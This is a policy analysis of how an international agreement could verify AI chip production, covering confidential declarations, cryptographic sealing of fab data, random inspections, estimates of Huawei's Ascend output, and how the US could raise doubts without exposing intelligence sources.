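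The career prospects of an international secretariat's staff could affect how well it protects declared data. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits staff to seven years of service. A chip secretariat would need fab engineers and accountants more than AI researchers, so the pay gap would probably be smaller. But many recruits would come from the companies they inspected and hope to return to the industry. A waiting period before they could join a competitor would protect secrets, though it would make hiring harder.

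The OPCW has detailed rules for confidential data that a chip secretariat could copy. Its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* allows the organisation to require only the minimum information it needs. Officials judge an item's sensitivity by how much damage its disclosure could do and how much selective advantage it could give to someone else, including another state. The second test fits the chip case well, because a yield figure of little interest to most governments would be very useful to one. The OPCW Preparatory Commission also planned breach procedures, a commission to settle confidentiality disputes, and an annual report on how the secretariat handled the data.

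An organization with neutral staff may still share a state's declarations with its rivals. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, parties routinely receive one another's declarations so that they can judge compliance themselves. The IAEA generally keeps a state's declarations from other states and reports its conclusions. Its statute also forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets. If Anyone Builds It's *Article XIII*, part of a draft AI treaty, quotes that clause. China would presumably want a similar rule to keep its declarations from other states. The United States would then have to accept conclusions without seeing the figures behind them, which it was unwilling to do with Iraq's declaration in 2002.

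| Custodian | Who employs the readers | Could export-control officials reach the data? | How a leak might come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct exchange | The rival government | Easily, by internal transfer | A new control that fits the data |
| Joint technical body | A body the parties control, or the parties themselves | Yes, if the parties receive the files | Access logs, or colleagues from the other side |
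| Neutral secretariat | The secretariat | Only through a leak, unless its rules give parties the declarations | Access logs and breach investigations |

A secretariat or joint body could also give each reader a slightly different copy, so that a leaked page could be traced to the reader who received it. The copies should differ in wording or layout, because different numbers would make some of them false. Marked copies would not help identify an official who told a friend at BIS that SMIC was short of memory.

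A neutral secretariat that follows the IAEA's rule looks like the safest holder of China's most sensitive figures. However, one well-placed leak would still be enough to make it fail, which is a reason to give it less data.

### Ways to declare less

| Method | What it hides | Question inspectors can no longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| National totals instead of plant figures | Which plants matter most | Is this plant making what the state declared? |
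| Ranges instead of exact numbers | The exact size of a shortage | Do inputs and outputs agree closely? |
| Delayed release | Today's bottleneck | Is the state breaking the limit now? |
| No supplier or tool identities | Whom to cut off | Did the plant get inputs that no seller reported? |
| Managed access on site | Process settings, machine makes and layout | What is in the part that inspectors may not see? |

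**National totals** cannot be checked by inspecting a single plant. Suppose a state declares 20,000 advanced wafers a month from 20 plants, and an inspector finds one plant starting 3,000. If the state had declared 1,000 for that plant, she would have caught the discrepancy, but she cannot compare one plant's output with a national total. A total may also reveal individual companies' output. Statistical offices often withhold a total when one or two companies account for most of it, because competitors could work out those companies' figures. A Chinese total for advanced wafers might consist mostly of SMIC's output.

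If the agreement allows 250,000 chips a year and a state declares only a range of 200,000 to 300,000, nobody can tell whether it has complied. Drafters can avoid this by putting the edge of a range exactly at the limit. Ranges also weaken the material balance, and that problem is harder to fix. If the state reports using between 1.9 and 2.1 million HBM stacks, with eight in each chip, the range is wide enough to hide 25,000 chips. Repeated declarations also reveal more than a single one, because when a state moves from one range to the next, a rival learns that the figure has just crossed the boundary.

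**Delay.** The hypothetical state from earlier sections needs three years to replace its foreign memory. If its rival learned of the shortage two years late, only one year of harm would remain, and the expected loss would fall from 225,000 chips to 75,000, as under a two-year standstill. But a state that began cheating on the day it signed could hide two years of production before inspectors had any figures to check. The parties could reduce this problem by giving the secretariat current figures and each other two-year-old ones.

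The secretariat could replace company names with codes, so that "Supplier 7" always meant the same company. It could then match a seller's report of a shipment with the buyer's report of a delivery, and tell the parties only whether the two reports agreed. This would restore much of the cross-checking that is lost when names are left out. Codes offer little protection when few companies make a product, and only three companies outside China make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A large shipment might also be recognisable from its size.

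**Managed access** means that inspectors visit under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* lets a state point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and irrelevant to the inspection, as long as it still demonstrates compliance. In a fab, staff could cover nameplates and the screens that show process settings, while inspectors counted the sealed boxes that carry wafers between machines. If staff closed off a whole bay, the inspectors could not rule out a second production line inside. The state would need to offer other evidence, such as the bay's electricity records or a view from the doorway.

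### Sealing a declaration

These methods all withhold some facts from the custodian, either permanently or for a time. A state can use cryptography to commit to a complete declaration at the start while keeping the contents at home.

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposed such a scheme for North Korea. Earlier American plans had asked North Korea to list its nuclear weapons, materials and facilities in detail at the start. According to the paper, North Korea did not want to hand over a target list that could enable a preventive attack. Washington wanted a correct and complete declaration. China would have a similar objection to declaring its fabs, but it would fear a ban on parts rather than an attack.

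Glaser and Philippe (2017) developed a forerunner of this idea in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*. Most states were reluctant to make a baseline declaration of their warheads, so they explored ways to encourage early steps towards one.

Adapted to a state with 20 chip plants, the scheme would work as follows.

1. The state writes one entry for each plant, with its address, wafer starts, good dies, HBM and stocks.
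2. It adds a long random number to each entry. Without this number, a rival could guess likely figures and test each guess against the seal.
3. It computes a cryptographic hash of each entry, as the United States could do for its record of prior knowledge. The hash serves as the entry's digital fingerprint.
4. It joins the fingerprints in pairs and computes a new fingerprint of each pair, then repeats this until only one remains. Computer scientists call the structure a Merkle tree. With 20 plants, the state fills 12 spare places with dummy entries to make 32, and reaches the final fingerprint after five rounds.
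5. It publishes the final fingerprint, which would fit on a slip of paper.
6. To open one plant's entry later, it reveals the entry, the random number and the five neighbouring fingerprints on the way to the top. Anyone can then recompute the final fingerprint and compare it with the published one. The other 19 entries stay hidden.

If the state had altered the opened entry after publishing the seal, the two fingerprints would differ. The same test would reveal a change to an unopened entry whenever the state had to open it.

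Philippe and colleagues also divide each entry into layers. For a weapons storage site, the outer layer would give the type of facility, its location and its status, while the separately fingerprinted inner layer would give warhead and missile numbers. A fab's address could go in the outer layer and its memory stocks in the inner one. The inspecting side would supply a second random number for each entry, which would prove that the state had made the seal after receiving it. In later years, each new seal could include the fingerprint of the one before, which would commit the state to its whole history of declarations.

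The secretariat would then hold only a fingerprint of each entry until the state opened it, so an American official could obtain much less. But the agreement would have to treat a state's refusal to open an entry, or a claim to have lost it, as a breach.

### What random opening would catch

Suppose that one of the 20 entries is false and inspectors pick five at random for the state to open. The chance that the false entry is among them is

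$$1-\frac{\binom{19}{5}}{\binom{20}{5}}=\frac{5}{20}=25\%.$$

Once the entry is opened, inspectors still have to visit the plant and compare it with the entry to show that the entry is false. If a visit would expose the falsehood four times out of five, the overall chance of catching it is 20 per cent.

Whether a 20 per cent chance of detection is enough depends on the penalty. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) uses a standard rule from cryptography that the threat of detection deters cheating if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the expected gain. At 20 per cent, the penalty would have to be more than five times what the state hoped to gain. Losing access to H200s might deter a small fraud, but probably not a secret programme that promised a decisive lead.

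Opening more entries raises the chance of including a false one, but only slowly. If one of the 20 entries were false, inspectors would have to open 18 to have a 90 per cent chance of including it. If two were false, opening five would include at least one of them about 45 per cent of the time.

Repeating the draw also helps. If the same plant's entry stayed false for four years and inspectors drew five entries from the full list of 20 each year, they would have a 68 per cent chance of opening the false one at least once. Choosing five new plants each year would cover all 20 in four years, but the state would know which plants the inspectors had finished with and could cheat there.

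Neither side should be able to influence the draw. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests using public random number generators for a similar task, choosing which missile silos a state must show to be empty. Philippe and colleagues accept that North Korea might want to choose the order itself and begin with sites that others already know. But if China chose the first five plants, it would leave out the false one.

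### What sealing cannot do

A seal covers only the plants a state declares. If the state declares 20 plants and leaves out a twenty-first, inspectors could open all 20 sealed entries, find every one correct and still not know about the missing plant.

Philippe and colleagues offer a partial answer. They lay a grid of 151,200 points over a map of North Korea, which would seal an entry for every point, including the empty ones. They expect the country to have only 100 to 200 sites to declare. If the United States suspected a place, it would name the point, and North Korea would have to reveal the entry for it. If North Korea had declared a site there, the inspection could wait. If it had declared the point empty, it would have to accept a special inspection.

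The same grid drawn as a rectangle around China would have about eight million points, which a computer could easily handle. China would have to commit to an answer for every location before it knew which ones the United States would ask about. But someone would still have to suspect the right place, and an accusation based on intelligence creates other problems. The grid also works better for a fab, which fills its own site, than for a small packaging line inside an ordinary electronics factory.

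The hash function used to seal a declaration can also become insecure over time. In 2017, researchers produced two different documents with the same fingerprint under SHA-1, an older one. A state that could do this with the function behind its seal could prepare two declarations and decide later which to reveal. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several functions so that the seal holds if any one of them is still secure. Each side could contribute a function it trusts.

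### Separating the answer from the data

Opening an entry reveals everything in it, including facts that inspectors may not need. Daley asks for a stricter standard he calls filterability, meaning that a monitoring system should be able to separate information about compliance from everything else the data could show. The inspected state should also be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on.

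A promise to release only yes-or-no answers would not meet this standard. Suppose a rival knows only that China makes fewer than about a million AI chips a year, but can ask the secretariat whether output is above any level it names. Each answer can halve the range, so ten answers would narrow the figure to within about 1,000 chips. Daley wants the parties to test how much a system leaks when questions are repeated and when its answers are combined with other data. A sensible agreement on chips would specify which questions a party may ask and how often.

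Daley's warning about stored data also applies to these declarations, because better analysis can extract more from the same figures. The declaring state has to allow for that when it signs, so a technically stronger monitor can make agreement harder. Daley recommends limiting how long monitors keep data. Sealing the declarations also helps, because a secretariat can't reanalyse figures it never received.

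A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, combine sealed entries with such proofs to track warheads and check treaty limits while keeping sensitive details confidential. A state could use the same method to prove that the wafer figures in its 20 sealed entries add up to the national total it announced.

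Most recent work on minimal disclosure concerns how countries use AI chips, which is a harder problem than counting them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an earlier finding that zero-knowledge proofs are too inefficient at the scale of AI training, and a proposal to run the checks on a neutral computer cluster that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart called mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Both objections are weaker for a capacity declaration, which might contain only a few hundred numbers a quarter. The difficult part would be making sure the numbers matched the factory's actual capacity.

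Cankaya's design shows how a verifier could check computing work without taking the records away. Monitoring devices record activity in a data centre, but the verifier receives only signed fingerprints. The verifier later picks a random sample, and the owner enters those records into a closed computer system that both sides help to check. The system then releases an answer in an agreed format. Confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. The design is a working draft that invites criticism and has not been tested. A related conference paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), develops the evidence-gathering stage and leaves the judgement about compliance to later steps.

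The results so far are modest. Daley reports that researchers recently measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but he cautions that this does not show a whole regime could do the same against a hostile state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies more than 20 verification mechanisms but also lists open research problems. A drafter should therefore not make a chip agreement depend on this technology, although its simplest part, sealing, is ready to use.

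Cankaya argues that coarse totals, such as the share of computing power spent on training, are little help in judging whether a country is obeying detailed rules on AI. That objection is weaker for chips, because an agreement to limit production would cap total output.

Cankaya's other worry applies fully. When two figures disagree, the mismatch alone doesn't show whether the cause was fraud, a faulty device or a clerical error. Cheating becomes safe if the parties excuse every mismatch, but the agreement soon collapses if they treat every one as fraud. Cankaya wants them to agree in advance on a series of further disclosures that ends in a finding of error or malice. For a chip plant, the secretariat might ask first for monthly totals, then for the plant's own figures and finally for its production records. A state would have to reveal very little unless its figures had an unexplained gap.

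### A staged sequence

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the strongest verification systems in nuclear arms control all followed weaker ones. Inspectors visited research reactors before they covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker also notes that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are. The United States and the Soviet Union also told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. These precedents make a list of fabs look achievable, but they don't show that states would also disclose the fabs' capacity figures.

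A sequence for chips might look like this, with each stage lasting about a year.

| Stage | What each side opens | Who sees it | What inspectors can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The seal on its full declaration, and last year's total of finished AI chips | Everyone | Only that later entries match the seal |
| 2 | Plant addresses, and the process generation at each | Parties see addresses; the secretariat sees both | Whether five plants, drawn at random, fit their entries |
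| 3 | Wafers, good dies, HBM and stocks at each plant | The secretariat | Whether the material balance closes |
| 4 | HBM shipments, with codes for company names | The secretariat | Whether makers and packagers report the same stacks |

Both sides would publish their seals on the same day, so neither could adjust its declaration after seeing the other's. In the second stage, the secretariat would keep the data on process generations to itself because that data could trigger tool bans, as the case of Huali's line in Shanghai suggests. The United States could respond to each completed stage by granting more chip licences or extending the standstill.

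The early stages would verify very little. A state could collect the first rewards and leave before anyone looked at its plants, so those rewards should be small. Baker's history also supports caution, since the weaker nuclear systems missed some serious violations and governments greatly strengthened inspections only after Iraq had come close to building a bomb.

Signs of failure could include China asking to correct an entry just after the draw had selected it, declaring wider ranges each year or closing off more of a fab at each visit. An occasional correction is normal, and a secretariat that never received one should probably be suspicious. But if most corrections arrived between the draw and the inspection, the random openings would no longer deter false entries.

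Other warning signs would appear on the American side, such as new controls on the very items that China had just opened, or searches of the secretariat's files unrelated to an inspection. Washington might also respond to every successful check by demanding closer access. Mismatches that remained unexplained from one year to the next would be a warning to both governments. If several of these signs appeared together, the parties could stop at the current stage while they investigated, and the entries that China had not yet opened would stay sealed.

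## Checking a declaration without exposing intelligence

When the secretariat opens a sealed entry, it can compare the figures with the plant and with what suppliers declared. The United States would also compare them with its own intelligence on Chinese chip production. If the figures did not match the intelligence, American officials would have to decide how much to say, because a detailed objection could show China where their information came from.

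### What American officials can see

Licence records are the firmest evidence, but they cover only foreign sales to China and leave out Chinese production. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, told Congress that very few H200s had reached China and that his department had supplied a confidential list of licence applications for them, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Toolmakers' sales records help show how much Chinese fabs could produce.

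Both kinds of record are incomplete. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026) mentions a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over illegal transshipment of chip-making tools and reports that BIS has 25 enforcement officials stationed abroad. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) sent Kessler a letter that month quoting reporting that a gap in the foundry rules might be letting "an unknown number" of advanced chips reach Beijing.

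Even perfect tool records would not show how a fab divides its wafers between products. Estimates of wafer capacity differ widely. China made about 30,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*. The investment bank Jefferies expected SMIC alone to have capacity for nearly 50,000. The broker Mizuho put the yield of Huawei's Ascend 910C at around 30 per cent, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). If that is the share of dies that work, and a wafer holds 80 dies, SMIC would make 144,000 more AI chips a year for every 1,000 wafers a month it moved from phone chips to the two-die 910C.

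Teardowns show who made a chip and by what process. In December 2025 TechInsights, which China had barred its organisations from helping, found that SMIC had made a new Huawei phone processor with an improved process, according to Bloomberg Government's *China's Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025). TechInsights had earlier found parts from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix in the 910C. But taking apart a few chips cannot show how many others contain the same parts.

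Satellite images can show a new fab, its power lines and its cooling plant, but not what is on the wafers. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, and a large fab draws far more. They also think nobody can currently build a covert fab that could make frontier AI chips. A hidden plant is therefore more likely to be a small packaging line.

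The public can't judge how much intercepted messages, agents and hacked computers add to this. CNAS's *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement with Intelligence* (2025) describes the help BIS gets from the intelligence agencies as ad hoc, and the relevant resources at the CIA and the National Security Agency as underused.

### Estimates of Huawei's output

The best-known American figure comes from Kessler's testimony to a congressional hearing on 12 June 2025. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported him as saying that Huawei would be able to make only 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Combs, in *China's AI and semiconductor sector showing strong growth despite US export controls*, quotes him as putting Huawei's "production capacity" for the year "at or below 200,000". That is a ceiling on one company's capacity, and Kessler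 did not specify whether it included chips built from TSMC's dies. McGuire later described it as an assertion that China would make 200,000 AI chips, which is a forecast of a whole country's output.

Outside estimates were mostly higher, but they counted different things. Mizuho forecast shipments of 700,000 Ascend chips of all models. Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports an estimate by the think tank CSIS that Huawei might have enough dies in stock for a million 910Cs, or about 750,000 finished ones. The SemiAnalysis figure that McGuire quoted was only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, but SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put the year's output at 805,000 units and said that Huawei was relying on a "die bank" of chips from TSMC. The two SemiAnalysis figures differ by at least half a million chips, and the difference in what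 they cover may explain much of the gap.

In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly twice the number expected for 2025, according to RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*. The same report put total Ascend output for 2026 at up to 1.6 million dies, which should not be confused with 1.6 million chips. The projections included dies already in Huawei's inventory, as a reprint by IEEE ComSoc shows.

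Later counts suggest that about 800,000 was right. The market research firm IDC found that Huawei shipped around 812,000 AI chips in China in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000. The Wall Street Journal puts 2026 shipments at 1.5 million, twice the previous year's, which implies about 750,000 for 2025.

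| Source | Date | Figure for 2025 | What it counts | Foreign-made dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mizuho, in TechNode | May 2025 | 700,000 | Shipments, all Ascend models | Not specified |
| Kessler, in Combs | June 2025 | 200,000 or fewer | Huawei's capacity for Ascend chips | Not specified |
| SemiAnalysis | 2025 | 805,000 | Ascend units produced | Included |
| Bloomberg, in RCR Wireless | September 2025 | About 300,000 | Planned output, 910C only | Includes dies in stock, of unstated origin |
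| McGuire, main case | December 2025 | 400,000 | Finished 910Cs | Shares of TSMC and SMIC unknown |
| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | 800,000 | Finished 910Cs | Shares of TSMC and SMIC unknown |
| IDC, in Khaleej Times | April 2026 | 812,000 | Shipments in China | Not separated |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | 800,000 | Ascend units produced | Included |

These later counts may share sources, and Epoch AI warns that its figures carry significant uncertainty because companies rarely disclose exact sales. Huawei's revenue provides a rough check. The company earned $7.5 billion from AI processors in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. That is about $9,200 per chip if it sold 812,000 chips, but $37,500 if it sold 200,000, which is close to the roughly $40,000 that Epoch AI gives for Nvidia's far more powerful B300. So 200,000 looks much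 too low as a count of all the AI chips Huawei sold.

Much of Huawei's 2025 output used TSMC dies and Korean memory that it had stockpiled or smuggled. Kessler may still have been right if he meant only what Huawei could make without them. McGuire's high case was close to the later counts, but it probably still overstated Huawei's computing power, because he assumed that every chip would be a 910C and the later totals include weaker models.

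No official production figure for 2026 seems to be public, and Kessler's prepared statement that July did not give one. The closest is a Bloomberg report, cited in a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025), that the decision to allow H200 sales took account of estimates that 910C capacity would reach "a few million" in 2026. The Committee's chairman asked the Commerce Department for the evidence. In six months, the estimates behind American policy had gone from 200,000 chips at most to millions, though for different years. The low estimate supported the existing controls, and the high one supported relaxing them. Both estimates may have been honest, and Kessler had warned in June 2025 that China was catching up quickly. But a Chinese official would still have reason to distrust the next American estimate.

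The outside estimates for 2026 agree more closely. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect 1.5 million chips, as does the Journal. Citing the Institute for Progress, Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that Huawei would probably produce 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing capacity as the United States. Comparing that figure with a count of chips requires knowing the mix of chip models, because it measures computing power.

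Epoch AI believes that half of Huawei's 2026 chips, or 750,000 units, are 950PRs, which use a slower kind of memory instead of HBM. A material balance that counts only HBM stacks would miss all of them. The agreement should therefore define an AI chip by its performance and require packagers to report every kind of memory they attach.

### Objecting and staying silent

If China had declared 200,000 Ascend chips for 2025, the declaration would have matched the official American estimate. If the later counts are right, some 600,000 chips would have gone undetected, and an honest declaration of 800,000 would have seemed exaggerated.

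Suppose instead that American intelligence has the true figure. The more precisely the United States objects, the more it reveals about its source. Hundreds of people may know roughly how many chips a plant packages in a year, but perhaps only six see the count for March. If an American diplomat disputes the March figure, Chinese investigators have six people to question. If the figure came from an intercepted message, they will change the system that carried the message.

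China could also deliberately probe for American sources. It might declare slightly wrong figures for five plants and wait to see which ones the United States queried. Two queries would show where American intelligence was good, and none would suggest that China could safely lie more.

Staying silent about a false declaration is also risky, because each year's material balance starts from the stocks declared the year before. If China left 200,000 dies out of its opening declaration and nobody objected, every later balance would add up without them, and China could use them to build 100,000 two-die chips without creating a discrepancy. If the United States complained three years later, China would ask why Washington had accepted the figure until then.

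Drafters can easily remove part of this disadvantage by having every party attach the same sentence to each declaration it receives, reserving the right to question any figure later. Because the sentence would never vary, it would reveal nothing about what the party knew.

### Judging a discrepancy

Suppose China declares 250,000 AI chips for a year and the American estimate runs from 200,000 to 450,000. The estimate does not contradict the declaration, which is inside the range. An official who compared the declaration with the middle of the range, 325,000, would be wrong to conclude that China had hidden 75,000 chips.

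A short calculation shows how little support the estimate gives to that suspicion. Assume that the analysts think there is a 90 per cent chance that the true number lies in their range, and that their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Compare two possibilities, an honest 250,000 and a true total of 350,000 with 100,000 chips hidden. The estimate fits the second only 1.08 times as well as the first. If an official began with a one in ten suspicion of cheating on that scale, which is odds of 1 to 9, the new odds are

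$$\frac{1}{9} \times 1.08 \approx 0.12,$$

or a probability of 10.7 per cent. The estimate has barely moved it, so an accusation would rest almost entirely on what the official already believed.

Better data on memory would help much more. If every chip takes eight HBM stacks, the American range implies 1.6 to 3.6 million stacks, and the declaration implies two million. Suppose reports from memory makers and packagers show that China used between 1.9 and 2.2 million. China must then have made between 237,500 and 275,000 chips, and the United States would have resolved most of its doubt without revealing its own estimate.

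A declaration of 100,000, by contrast, would be only half the bottom of the range. On the same bell curve, the estimate would be about 20,000 times less likely if the true figure were 100,000 than if it were 300,000. That ratio should not be taken literally, because it assumes that the analysts know how wrong they can be. Kessler's figure was off by a factor of four if it was meant to cover everything Huawei made.

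There could also be an innocent explanation. China might have counted only chips with Chinese-made dies, or only those with HBM. Or it might have counted only Huawei's chips, which made up about half of the AI chips that Chinese vendors shipped in 2025, according to IDC. Any of these could halve an honest total. A declaration of 100,000 would therefore justify a formal request for China's accounts, and a visit if the answer was poor, but not yet an accusation of cheating.

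### Six steps from doubt to accusation

The procedure below lets the United States investigate doubts about a declaration while revealing as little intelligence as possible at each stage. It is a proposal, though several steps have precedents.

| Step | What the United States does | What China learns about American sources |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare with open sources | Checks the figure privately against accounts, trade data, commercial satellite images and outside estimates | Nothing |
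| 2. Ask a general question | Asks what China counted and how | That the United States has doubts, but not why |
| 3. Request a material balance | Has the secretariat ask for the year's dies, memory, scrap and stocks | Which stage is in doubt, if the request covers only one |
| 4. Seek managed access | Asks for visits to several plants without giving reasons | Roughly which plants matter |
| 5. Pass a lead to inspectors | Gives the secretariat a place or document in confidence | Little, unless inspectors go straight to it |
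| 6. Accuse | Shows evidence to the other parties | As much as it takes to convince them |

Much of the early checking can rely on public facts. In September 2026 Huawei announced that it had shipped more than 1,000 AI computing systems, each with hundreds of chips, according to Reporter.gr's *Το σχέδιο της Huawei να γίνει η «Nvidia της Κίνας»*. If each had 384 chips, like Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, the systems would contain at least 384,000 chips. If China's declarations for the years in question came to much less, the United States could ask why and cite only Huawei's announcement. An official who knew the answer from an intercept could do the same, as long as the public evidence justified the question by itself.

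The general question needs a deadline, or China could stall while it moved equipment. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a party ten days to answer a request for clarification. It also lets any party demand a challenge inspection, but none has done so in almost thirty years, partly because the demand is itself a public accusation. The IAEA has found it easier to look into suspect sites under its Additional Protocol, where, as Baker notes, the political bar for inspecting them is much lower. The bar for visits under a chip agreement should be just as low.

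Frequent visits also protect sources. Suppose China's declaration has a false entry for one of its 20 plants, and China thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the United States has a source there. Inspectors choose five plants to visit. They are sure to include the false one if they have a tip, and have a 25 per cent chance of including it if they don't. If they visit that plant, China should raise its estimate that there is a source from 50 to 80 per cent. If inspectors normally visit ten plants, the estimate should rise only to 67 per cent. The public draw described earlier can't provide this cover, because anyone can check which plants it selected. The secretariat would need a separate set of visits that it chose in private, most of them at random.

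The United States might have to skip the early steps if it learned that China was about to move a large hidden stock of chips. It could go directly to the inspectors, who could act without announcing why.

### The satellite images of North Korea

In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single run two years earlier. Inspectors took samples, and chemical analysis suggested that there had been several runs. They suspected that two undeclared sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex held waste that would show whether there had been more than one. American satellites had photographed what looked like attempts to disguise one of the sites with earth and newly planted trees. In February 1993, the IAEA's staff showed the images to the agency's board at a closed meeting, and the board called on North Korea to let inspectors into both sites.

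The images persuaded the board partly because they weren't the only evidence. The inspectors' own samples had already shown that the declaration was wrong, though not how much plutonium was missing. In a chip dispute, a material balance that failed to close could likewise give the secretariat its own reason to ask for access.

The disclosure also did fairly little harm to American intelligence. It showed North Korea that its disguise had failed, but North Korea already knew that American satellites passed over Yongbyon, and no agent was at risk. Evidence about chip output would usually be riskier to disclose. A photograph can't show how many dies came off a production line, so the most convincing proof would probably be an internal document or a witness, and either could help China identify a human source.

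North Korea did not comply. It objected that the agency was relying on intelligence from a hostile state, and in March it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the withdrawal in June, but inspectors did not get into the two sites in the following years. North Korea had other grievances, including American military exercises with South Korea, so the images don't fully explain its response. Still, convincing the board did not make North Korea open the sites, and the United States should expect that an accusation against China might end the inspections.

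### Eavesdropping through the inspectors in Iraq

In Iraq, American intelligence gave information to inspectors, as it did in North Korea's case, but it also collected information through them. The Washington Post reported in March 1999 that it had eavesdropped using equipment hidden, without UNSCOM's knowledge, in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras. UNSCOM was also intercepting Iraqi communications itself to learn how Iraq hid banned items, which made it hard to distinguish inspection from spying.

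The story broke after inspectors had left Iraq, but it seemed to confirm what Iraq had alleged for years and gave Iraq a respectable reason to keep them out. They returned only in November 2002, when Iraq was under threat of war.

A chip agreement might need cameras and sensors inside Chinese fabs. If one turned out to contain an American transmitter, China could expel the inspectors, and most governments would sympathise with China. Both sides should therefore be able to pick monitoring devices at random from a batch and take them apart, so that nobody could prepare a clean one for inspection.

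Blix, as head of UNMOVIC, insisted that governments should give inspectors leads and get no secrets in return. The same rule would suit a chip secretariat. An intelligence agency that supplied a tip would learn the result only when every other party did. The agencies would dislike this, since learning whether a tip was right helps them improve their sources.

Passing leads in private also limits the damage when they are wrong. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Blix's inspectors visited sites that intelligence agencies had suggested and found no weapons of mass destruction at any of them. If Washington had shared its claims about those sites only with the inspectors, they would have corrected the claims without humiliating anyone.

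### Chinese intelligence on allied fabs

China would face the same choice over TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix. Its analysts would start with more public information about those companies, but the same percentage error would amount to far more chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, so a 15 per cent error in a Chinese estimate would be 885,000 chips, more than Huawei made in all of 2025. China would therefore have even less justification than the United States for making an accusation based on an estimate alone.

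China's sources might also be easier to expose. In 2023 South Korean prosecutors charged a former Samsung executive with taking plans of a Samsung chip plant to build a copy in China. He denied it, and the case does not show that Chinese intelligence was involved. But if China asked about a packaging line that appeared only in a confidential floor plan, Samsung would suspect theft and call the police. The secretariat should not have to pass leads to prosecutors, or China would never submit any. Korean and Taiwanese legislators may find that hard to accept.

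The companies would also worry that China could collect secrets, such as a plant's yield, by asking repeated questions. Answers should go only to the secretariat, which would tell China whether they resolved its doubt. The same limit would have to apply to American questions about SMIC.

### The temptation to sanction an undeclared plant

The procedure assumes that a government which finds an undeclared plant wants it counted, but BIS might prefer to leave it out. Suppose American intelligence finds a hidden packaging line making 4,000 AI chips a month. If the United States gives inspectors the location and they arrive three months later, the line makes another 12,000 chips before the agreement covers it. If BIS instead quietly cuts off the line's supply of some parts and halves its output, the line keeps making 24,000 uncounted chips a year.

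A challenge would clearly improve the count, but an export-control official may prefer not to make one. After a challenge, China could declare the line late, accept a small penalty and keep it running. The challenge might also expose the source that found the line, whereas cutting off the line's parts would reveal less, because a shortage could have many causes. The strength of this argument depends on whether the agreement caps total production. Under a cap, chips from the newly declared line would use up part of China's allowance, so China would gain little by keeping it. Without a cap, BIS would have a real reason to stay silent.

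American officials already hold back what they know about Chinese companies when it suits them. According to The Standard, Reuters reported in June 2026 that the Commerce Department had delayed adding more than 100 companies, flagged as security risks, to the Entity List to avoid tension with Beijing. The government could delay challenging a declaration for the same reason.

The agreement could require each party to report a suspected undeclared plant within, say, 60 days, and forbid new controls on the plant until inspectors had asked to see it. Nobody could enforce the deadline directly, since only the United States would know when its suspicion began. But if BIS added a plant to the Entity List before the United States had reported it to the secretariat, every party could see that the United States had skipped the procedure. CNAS's proposal to place intelligence staff beside BIS's lawyers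 and engineers would make the rule harder to keep, because the people who learned of a hidden plant would work closely with those who could sanction it.

Private letters to suppliers would be harder to detect than a published listing. China might guess from a sudden shortage of parts that BIS had found its hidden production line, but it could hardly complain without admitting that the line existed.
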